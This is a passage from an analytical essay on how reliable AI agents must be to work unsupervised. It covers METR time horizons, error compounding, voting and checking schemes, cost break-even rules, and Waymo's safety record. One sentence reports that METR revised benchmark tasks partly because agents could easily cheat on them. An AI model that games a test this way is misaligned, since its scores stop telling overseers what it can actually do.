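| 50% | 100% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 32% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 15% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 1.4% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 1.4 minutes |

An agent with an even chance of completing two days' work would therefore reach three nines only on jobs that take a person less than a minute and a half. Exponential growth closes even a gap this large fairly quickly. When failures are rare, an agent's failure rate on tasks of a fixed length is inversely proportional to its half-life, so one more nine requires a half-life ten times as long, or about 3.3 doublings. That would take about 21 months at the long-run pace METR measured, 14 at the pace since 2023 and 10 at the pace since 2024.

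At the slowest of these rates, agents would gain 2.8 nines in five years, which happens to match Karpathy's recollection that Tesla gained two or three in about the same time. His march of nines is compatible with METR's trend, because adding nines at a constant rate means the failure rate falls exponentially. People discouraged by the march may disagree with people encouraged by the trend only about the pace, or about how many nines a job needs.

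The half-life model also shows how a company could hand over its work gradually, giving an agent each job once it is reliable enough for that job. Suppose that paying an invoice takes a person five minutes and that an agent's 16-hour horizon on software tasks applies to invoices too. The agent would get about 3.6 invoices in 1,000 wrong. The owner might already accept that error rate for sorting mail, but might not let the agent pay bills until the rate was a tenth as high, or about one in 2,800.

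### Where the half-life model breaks down

Agents' time horizons shrink more than the half-life model predicts when the required success rate rises. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR initially gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, whereas the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate.

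One reason may be that GPT-5's success depended heavily on the task, and not only on its length. METR runs an agent on each task six times. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved a third and had mixed results on a third. If it had failed at the same constant rate on every task, its chance of success would have been 63% on a 90-minute task and 40% on a three-hour one. It would have succeeded in all six runs on at most 7% of the tasks and failed all six on at most 5%, so nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results, rather than only a third.

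A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes high success rates harder to reach. If an agent's half-life is one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half, its 50% horizon across all of them is 2.6 hours. The half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 50 minutes, but the true figure is 38 minutes, because the agent fails some of the harder tasks even when they are short.

The mixture also affects what developers have to do to gain a nine. They can reduce occasional slips by making the agent more careful, but if it always fails at a task, it has to learn something new. Both kinds of failure are common. Cotra says that METR's set includes 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. A later model could double its 50% horizon by learning to do more of the long tasks while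 failing just as often on the short ones, so the nines would improve more slowly than the 50% horizon.

In a review of its methods, METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these few failures have a large effect on the fitted curve. As an experiment, it changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. The half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours from a 50% horizon of 9 hours, so much of the mismatch between the model and the data disappears. But an agent that works unsupervised can't discard its failures on easy jobs, which make up most of the inbox.

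METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. One was a Weibull curve, which is common in studies of how long machines and patients survive:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the scale, and k determines whether the risk of failure per minute rises or falls as a task goes on. When k is 1, the risk is constant, as in the half-life model. METR's horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about one half, which means the risk is highest at the start and then declines. This would happen if the agent failed early on the tasks it couldn't do, leaving only the ones it could.

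The method that best predicted results on tasks METR had left out of the fit gives every model the same slope. This is encouraging for the case for steady improvement because, if the slope stays the same, horizons at all success rates grow in proportion, and the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does. An extra nine of reliability would take about four doublings instead of 3.3.

The raw figures seem to contradict this, because the 50% horizon was 4.6 times the 80% horizon for o3, 5.5 times for GPT-5 and about ten times for Opus 4.6. That could mean agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on shorter ones. But errors in the task lengths tend to push the 80% horizon down and, for the strongest models, the 50% horizon up. When METR corrected for these errors, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a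 ratio of about six. The widening may therefore be an artefact, but nobody has shown that it is, and METR considers the correction very uncertain.

The choice of curve makes a big difference on short tasks. On 1,000 five-minute tasks, Opus 4.6 would fail about 5 times according to the half-life model, 21 according to the shared-slope curve and 49 according to METR's standard curve. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days, its successors would reach one failure in 1,000 after about ten months on the half-life model, just under two years on the shared-slope curve and almost three and a half years on the standard curve. None of these estimates requires a jump in reliability, but they range from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2029.

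Measuring 99% horizons would narrow this range. METR expects them to follow a similar trend, because 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. But measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which METR says are hard to design and to time people on. The results would also be more sensitive to flaws in tasks. If one short task in fifty is impossible because of a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent will score only 98%, so it will have no 99% horizon. The same flaw would hardly affect a 50% horizon. Such flaws are fairly common. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat.

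### When mistakes cause more mistakes

Ord's model also assumes that an agent is no more likely to fail late in a task than early on. Sinha and colleagues tested a similar assumption by giving models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the information it needed and never had to decide what to do next, so any failure had to come from carrying out the plan.

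They first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and didn't let them reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to have the correct total. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Larger models lasted considerably longer, even though nearly all the models could do a single step reliably. But accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, so the error rate wasn't constant.

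The decline could have come from the growing amount of text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on the 100th turn. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so the amount of text mattered. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They use the term "self-conditioning" for a model becoming more likely to make errors after seeing its own earlier ones. Researchers in imitation learning had warned about this compounding of errors.

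Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on the 100th turn when their history contained no errors, but they still became less accurate as the share of errors in that history rose. This self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. Their accuracy on the 100th turn stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

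Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to aim for a correct result instead of continuing whatever pattern it sees. Or the model may be less influenced by its past because the software deletes its earlier reasoning. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that didn't reason, which supports the second explanation and means engineers can get some of the benefit without retraining. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

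A different way of training and running models stopped self-conditioning, which making them bigger had not done. This weakens the simplest version of the case for steady improvement. METR's smooth curve includes the switch to reasoning models, so we can't use it to tell how long the growth in horizons would have continued without new methods. Someone who expects the trend to continue is probably also assuming that developers will keep finding such methods.

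Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one go. Sinha and colleagues gave models lists of words all at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the very large models they tested, such as DeepSeek-V3, couldn't get beyond six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error per 10,000 words. But on the same assumption, it could add up only about 98 words at 99% reliability and 10 at 99.9%.

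Adding numbers is much simpler than managing an inbox. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their addition test as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and may have several good plans to choose from. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one that simulates online shopping. But their scoring gives no credit to a model that notices and corrects a mistake, so it may underestimate agents where errors are easy to undo.

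### Clean tasks and company work

The trend could also hold on METR's tasks and fail elsewhere. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons, but its tasks are much tidier than most paid work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. For September 2026, it estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on tasks like METR's. The companies' figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

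Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks; METR didn't measure it. The figure describes the best model available, which may not be one that OpenAI or Google was using. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the gap shrank to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the contractors METR times are much slower than people who already know the code.

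If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would equal about five doublings, so at METR's pace since 2023, agents' performance on real work would trail the benchmark by less than two years. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months is short, but if the gap keeps widening, a company can't use doubling times from METR's chart to predict when agents will be ready for its own work.

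## The case that system design matters more than the model

A company that can't predict when models will be reliable enough may not have to wait for them. Engineers have long built dependable machines out of parts that sometimes fail, and on the third view they can do the same with agents. An agent's reliability depends on the whole system of models, checks, permissions and people, so an agent built on a model that errs on one step in a hundred can err far less often than that. The owner can then introduce the agent to an open setting gradually, giving it more to do as its record improves.

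*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the technology company Cognizant's announcement of its own research, describes reliability as "a systems challenge, not a model-size race". *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents, similarly concluded that teams get reliability from system design, not from new models or algorithms. But 17 of the 20 teams used leading proprietary models, so good design was adding to a good model rather than replacing it.

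According to a review on PREreview, a site for comments on research papers, practitioners make agents more reliable mainly through retries, fallbacks and human checkpoints, but the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues held the scaffold fixed. The study's scores therefore can't show how much a better scaffold would have helped.

### Voting and the halfway threshold

The simplest form of redundancy is to try each step several times and take the majority answer. Suppose a single try fails 1% of the time and failures are independent. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two tries fail, and with e as the error rate, the chance of that is

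3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.03%

If an agent gets a step wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five tries will be wrong about 0.001% of the time. On a 1,000-step job, using the majority of three tries at every step raises the agent's chance of finishing from almost zero to 74%, and using the majority of five raises it to 99%. The model is the same, but five tries per step require five times as many calls to it.

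*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports cutting a 5% error rate to 3.4 errors per million by having up to 13 copies of a small model vote. If the copies made errors independently, we would expect about the same result, with roughly six errors per million for 11 copies and one for 13.

When there are two possible answers, majority voting helps only if a single try is right more than half the time. A majority of five is right 68% of the time if a single try is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if a single try is right 40% of the time. In the second case, adding more votes lowers the accuracy further. The condition is a little looser when wrong tries scatter over many different answers, because the right answer then only has to be more common than any one wrong answer.

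A more economical rule keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by k votes. If a single try is right with probability p, and all the wrong tries agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this rule to a 1,000-step job, with a required lead of ten votes at each step.

| A single try is right | The agent finishes 1,000 steps |
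|---|---|
| 60% | almost never |
| 65% | 13% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 75% | 98% |
| 80% | 99.9% |

Even the 80% model would have almost no chance of finishing without voting. When voting is used, steady improvement in the model from 60% to 80% takes the agent from almost certain failure to finishing dependably. Someone who watched only the finished jobs would see a jump and might credit the newest model with a breakthrough. *Odds Law* (2026) traces the idea to John von Neumann, who showed that a machine built from unreliable parts can compute as reliably as anyone likes, provided the parts are better than a certain threshold.

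The steps in a real job vary in difficulty, and an agent can do the whole job only once it is reliable enough at the hardest step. A business owner might therefore see a sudden gain on each kind of job but a gradual gain across the whole business, as agents become able to do one kind after another.

### Checking instead of voting

If a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, the agent doesn't need to reach a reliability threshold. An agent that gets a step right one time in five needs five tries on average, and a perfect check rejects the wrong answers. Imperfect checks also help. *Odds Law* measures a check by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely it is to pass a right answer than a wrong one. When an answer passes, the odds that it is right are multiplied by this ratio. For an agent that is right 20% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 4. A check with a ratio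 of 100 raises them to 25 to 1, or a 96% chance, and a second, independent check of the same quality raises the chance to 99.96%.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated how many model calls a reliable agent needs when a wrong step leaves no later sign of error. Without checks, the number of calls for a job of n steps grows in proportion to n × log(n/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With a perfect check on each step, it grows only in proportion to n. They also calculated how often to check, since frequent checks take more computation but reduce the work wasted when a check fails. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they correctly predicted the most efficient interval at every level of checking overhead they tried. However, an ordinary program did the checking in these tests, and few people could write one to check an agent's handling of an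 inbox.

### A million steps without an error

The best-known demonstration of this approach uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models of the time managed five or six disks but failed almost completely beyond that. The team set out to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

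They gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before it answers. Each call received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system accepted the first answer to lead all others by three votes. It also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, because earlier tests had shown that a model that has gone wrong tends to produce long or malformed answers. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

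To choose the lead of three, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a sample of moves and calculated the smallest lead that would give a 95% chance of finishing. By their formula, a lead of three is enough for any model with an error rate below about 0.36%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the wrong answer would win about once in a billion moves.

At three votes per move, the job took more than three million calls. Few moves needed more than three rounds of voting, so nearly all the expense came in the first three. Using GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models the team considered. The number of votes per step grows only with the logarithm of the job's length, so at an error rate of 0.1%, going from a million steps to a billion would raise the lead an answer needs from three votes to four. The cost stays this low only if the job is split into small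 steps. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two calls would rarely agree on the whole sequence, and the cost would be more than 10,000 times higher according to the formula.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares the method to the codes that protect messages on a noisy line. Its theory doesn't extend to systems in which agents debate, because a debating agent can be persuasive and wrong, but the voters in the Hanoi experiment never saw one another's answers.

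The Tower of Hanoi suits the method in almost every way. The prompt gave the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. Every step had one right answer, so the software could count identical answers as votes. All the steps were about equally hard, the whole situation fitted into a few lines of text, and nothing changed between moves. The team could also estimate the error rate beforehand because they knew the right answers. A supplier's complaint has none of these properties. For example, two good replies to it would hardly ever match word for word, so another model would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, and it could be wrong too.

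Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight. In a preliminary experiment, they also let agents decide how to split a problem and vote on the split. This system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right. But multiplication is another task with fixed rules and a single right answer.

### When every try makes the same mistake

Redundancy works only to the extent that failures are independent. Suppose a tenth of an agent's failures have a cause that affects every try, such as an ambiguous instruction. A step with a 1% error rate will then fail at least 0.1% of the time, however many tries the agent makes. Taking a majority vote over five tries would raise the step's reliability from 99% to about 99.9%, rather than the 99.999% it would reach if all failures were independent.

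Traces of this problem appeared even in the Hanoi experiment. If failures had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but this happened considerably more often until the team discarded suspicious answers. Move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers the team published for that move, the model read one stack upside down and so tried to put disk 13 on disk 2.

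Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried almost the same voting method on a harder puzzle called Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two blocks of n pieces by sliding and jumping them along a row. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 pieces a side. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. The model hardly ever erred on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few, where extra votes only confirmed the mistake. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with 14 pieces, none with 15 and 96% with 16, so the length of the puzzle can't explain its failure at 15.

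Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving the model more context on the hard moves. When votes disagreed, they had the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, so that it could detect when a choice led to a contradiction. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of the 13-piece puzzles and GPT-5.2 solved all the 15-piece puzzles. The method still accepts any move on which the first votes are unanimous, so it would accept an error that appeared in all of them.

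An alternative is to use several different models, and Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggled with different moves. The results are less encouraging on questions of knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but no vote could identify which one. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes the same danger in a three-agent system, where the two weaker agents can fail together and outvote the strongest.

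A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of extra voters. If the average correlation between voters is ρ, then N of them give an average as steady as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks. By this formula, the 15 were worth about two independent voters.

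Chen also points out that voting cannot help when every model gets a question wrong. Across 67 models, this happened on 5.2% of problems in a competition maths benchmark and 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options. The maths figure rests on only 17 problems, but it is more than twice what Chen expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

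Choosing models for their diversity helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen this way with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, though on one the reduction was only 0.18 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. There the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got slightly fewer right. That trade-off could suit an unsupervised agent, which can pass undecided cases to a person.

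An agent that handles an inbox would probably benefit more from a second source of evidence than from a second model. Several models that read the same forged invoice may all classify it as genuine. Requiring the agent to confirm new bank details through a phone number already on file gives it evidence that the forger doesn't control.

### Long projects as bundles of short ones

Voting on each step requires someone to divide the work into steps first. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra argues that this may get easier as projects grow. A one-hour job, such as fixing a failing test, is hard to divide because each action depends on everything before it, and an eight-hour job is still awkward to split. But teams routinely divide a month's work, and almost every project that takes years of labour consists of smaller milestones. Cotra suspects that many large software projects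 are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each.

If that is true in a strong form, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would act as managers and divide up the goal, others would carry out the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that no agent needed to keep track of the whole project. Past that point, a modest increase in the time horizon would enormously expand what agents could do. Cotra also reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better measure of difficulty than the time one person needs.

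Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from a feel for the whole that their written tasks don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that feel might itself take two months, or about 350 working hours, which is more than four times the length of the tasks these agents can manage. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than any human team would, so Cotra expects the approach might succeed for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

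When a project is split into pieces, its success depends heavily on how consistently agents complete each one. A six-month project contains about 13 pieces of 80 hours each. If agents complete each piece 90% of the time, all 13 succeed in only a quarter of projects, and even at 99% the figure is 88%. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) makes the general point that splitting a task adds no redundancy, because each agent does a different part and every part has to succeed. The system therefore also needs a way to catch and redo failed pieces.

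A system can also fail because its plan is wrong. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a question about the paternal grandmother of a Scottish earl. When a small model planned the search, it started with the earl's mother instead of his father, and the later searches were competent but couldn't correct the error. When a larger model planned and the same small model searched, the system found the answer. Good design let the small model do most of the system's work, but it still needed a planner strong enough to divide the problem correctly.

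### Work that is easy to check, and work that isn't

Software offers the best evidence that agents can sustain very long projects by correcting themselves. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports experiments in which agents wrote their own tests and used them to keep improving a program. On two large projects, they did what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. The code was of low quality, and the agents tended to stop early and set poor priorities, but these problems didn't ruin the projects because the agents kept iterating.

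Error correction produces a threshold here too. Suppose every hundred changes to a program introduce five bugs. An agent that fixes only four of them will accumulate bugs until the program is unusable, while one that fixes all five can keep extending the program however long the project lasts. Redwood Research estimated that in March 2026 agents had a 50% chance of completing easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. It expected that range to rise to years or decades by the end of the year. But it expected agents to reach a 90% success rate only on tasks that would take a person hours or days, so error correction had made very long projects possible but not reliable.

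The same experiments suggest that system design has limits. Redwood Research estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on these tasks as on METR's tasks, and attributes most of the difference to the kind of task rather than to the scaffold. Weak judgment, which METR also found, held agents back where they couldn't easily check their own work.

Software can't quickly check most office work. Coding agents were a rare case among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, because a program could quickly test their output. The mistakes of an AI agent used in insurance came to light only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Defenders of system design can reply that many jobs are partly checkable. Software can confirm that an invoice matches an order and that the supplier's bank details haven't changed, even though it can't tell whether a letter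 will placate an angry customer. A business could automate the work that software can check and leave the rest to a person. That is sensible, but automating the rest would still require a model with better judgment.

### Whether a fenced-in agent counts

An agent surrounded by checks may no longer be in an unconstrained environment. In Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams they interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let an agent explore freely, in a sealed copy of its environment. These teams got reliability largely by narrowing the job, so their success is little evidence of how an agent would perform without those limits. The data are from April to November 2025, and newer models may have allowed longer runs, but the researchers suggest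 that teams could deliberately keep human checkpoints.

One reply is that limiting an agent's actions need not limit what it encounters. The inbox agent can receive messages from anyone even if it has a spending limit and needs approval for unusual payments. Many human employees deal with the open world under similar limits. An agent with a fixed set of actions still isn't unconstrained on the strict definition, but an owner who wants the bills paid may not care, provided the limits seldom get in the way.

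Whether the owner can keep loosening the agent's limits is a harder question. A good record with known suppliers is weak evidence about unknown ones, because each change brings in situations that the record doesn't cover. At 1,000 payments a month, the agent would have to go about three months without an error before its owner could be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 payments, and the count would start again with each new kind of payment.

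## How reliable an unsupervised agent has to be

A limit of one failed payment in 1,000 may be far too loose or stricter than the job needs, depending on how much a failed payment costs. The three views differ partly because their supporters have different jobs in mind. Defenders of system design would also rather limit the damage from failures, so that a less reliable agent is good enough. No single reliability target fits every open setting, but a simple calculation gives one for each job.

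### A break-even rule

An owner gains by leaving an agent unattended when

p × C < V

where p is the agent's failure rate, C is the cost of a failure and V is the value of the task. If a task is worth $20, the agent can fail on up to 1% of tasks when each failure costs $2,000, but on no more than 0.01% when each costs $200,000. Every tenfold increase in the cost of a failure calls for one more nine. For a $20 task, the three to five nines that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes work would suit failures costing between $20,000 and $2 million.

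Breaking even only makes the agent better than nothing. The owner could also pay someone to check each task, so leaving the agent alone has to beat that too. If a check costs k and catches a share d of failures, dropping it pays only when

p < k / (d × C)

The table assumes that a check costs $5 and catches 80% of failures, and it ignores the small cost of redoing the work.

| Cost of a failure | Unattended agent breaks even below | Checked agent breaks even below | Dropping the check pays below |
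|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1% | 3.75% | 0.31% |
| $20,000 | 0.1% | 0.375% | 0.031% |
| $200,000 | 0.01% | 0.0375% | 0.0031% |

An agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks, at $2,000 per failure, earns its owner an average of $10 a task unattended and $13 with the check. The agent is well worth using, but the owner should still keep the check. The cheaper the check, the more reliable the agent has to be before the owner should drop it. If software could do the same check for five cents, the owner should keep it until the agent failed less than once in 32,000 tasks. The agent would still count as unsupervised, because no person would be involved in the check.

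Failures that the owner can undo cost much less. Suppose the bank holds every payment for a day, which lets the owner reverse 95% of the wrong ones at $50 each. The rest still cost $200,000 each. The average failure then costs about $10,000, so the tolerable failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.2%, which lowers the required reliability by more than one nine. Rabanser's group told the US standards agency NIST in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that undo mechanisms are especially critical where no person can catch an error before it takes effect.

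The break-even rule uses averages, which can mislead when one failure could ruin the owner. At 1,000 payments a month and a failure rate of 0.01%, a $200,000 loss comes about once every ten months. A large company might treat that as a running cost, but a small one might not survive the first loss. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Their separate safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity, much as the break-even rule does, but it counts a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. In an inbox, a payment to a thief could cost thousands of times as much as a misfiled email, so an owner would need to replace those severity weights with actual dollar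 losses.

### Aviation and industrial standards

Safety engineers also set targets according to how bad a failure would be. The best-known target, used by the US Federal Aviation Administration, is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit applies to a single kind of failure. The target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 possible faults that could each cause a fatal accident, each fault is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one accident per billion hours. By the break-even rule, an hour of work worth $20 would need this standard only if a failure cost $20 billion.

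The standard IEC 61508 defines Safety Integrity Levels for industrial equipment, with stricter targets where a dangerous failure would do more harm. According to Rabanser and colleagues, level 4, the strictest, requires a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, or five nines of reliability. Princeton University wants NIST to write similar guidance for agents, with separate requirements for fields such as healthcare, finance and customer service.

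Adopting these numbers is easier than showing that an agent meets them. A manufacturer would need about three billion test hours without an accident to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a fault causes less than one accident per billion hours. So engineers analyse the design, list the ways it can fail and estimate how likely each is. US nuclear regulators model thousands of failure modes for reactors. Flight-critical software must also be deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same conditions.

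Language models offer much less to analyse. Nobody can list all their failure modes, and an agent may treat the same invoice differently on two runs, so its owner mostly has to judge its reliability by counting failures. At 1,000 payments a month, the agent would have to run for 25 years without an error to show 99.999% reliability.

### How often people fail

Many owners would settle for an agent as good as the person it replaces, if they knew how often that person failed. Data on human failures is unusually good for driving, because police record crashes and states estimate mileage. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calculates that human drivers in the places it serves have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, after adjusting for unreported crashes. So people drive 99.9996% of miles without an injury crash, which is better than five nines (99.999%).

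The number of nines depends on the unit. The same driver has a success rate of 99.996% per ten-mile trip and about 96% per year of 10,000 miles. Anyone who demands five nines has to specify whether they mean per action, per job or per year. The crash rate for human drivers also varies by place, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

A success rate that sounds high can be far too low by this standard. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system, in simulation and on a track. The system completed 99.7% of miles without a crash, but its crash rate of about three per 1,000 miles was still about 1,000 times that of an average human driver.

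Office work rarely leaves records as good as these, and unnoticed mistakes aren't recorded at all. Auditing a sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If an auditor rechecks 1,000 of a clerk's old invoices and finds five mistakes, the clerk's true error rate could plausibly be from 0.16% to 1.2%. METR's time horizons don't provide a human failure rate for software work either, because METR calculates the length of a task from the people who succeeded at it.

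### The safety record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the fullest precedent for giving a machine a dangerous job in an open setting. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its crash rates with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
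| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

This works out at about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. But even an 82% reduction is only three quarters of a nine. Waymo needed nearly all its nines just to match human drivers.

The figures are the company's own, though they draw on federally required crash reports and use methods from peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes that people would report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.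 The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

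Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the company says its cars haven't driven enough miles to judge their effect on deaths. The cars can also request information from a remote worker in confusing situations. That makes them less independent than "driverless" suggests, but no more supervised than an inbox agent that occasionally asks its owner a question.

### A slow climb, then wider limits

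According to IIHS, Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, in a limited way, Austin in 2024. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles early that year, and the total has since doubled about every five months on average. Regulators also loosened their limits in steps. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that until November 2025 California confined the cars to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south.

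Over the same period, Waymo's safety margin over human drivers hardly changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study that found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. Waymo reported 82% fewer after about 170 million miles and again after 271 million. The human benchmarks weren't identical, and keeping the same margin on harder streets would be an improvement. Still, these figures show no jump, and are consistent with a company that spent eleven years getting good enough for one city, then expanded to more places with roughly the same safety margin. We can't tell from them whether progress before 2020 came in leaps, although Karpathy's account of a flawless ride in about 2014, followed by years more work, suggests it was gradual.

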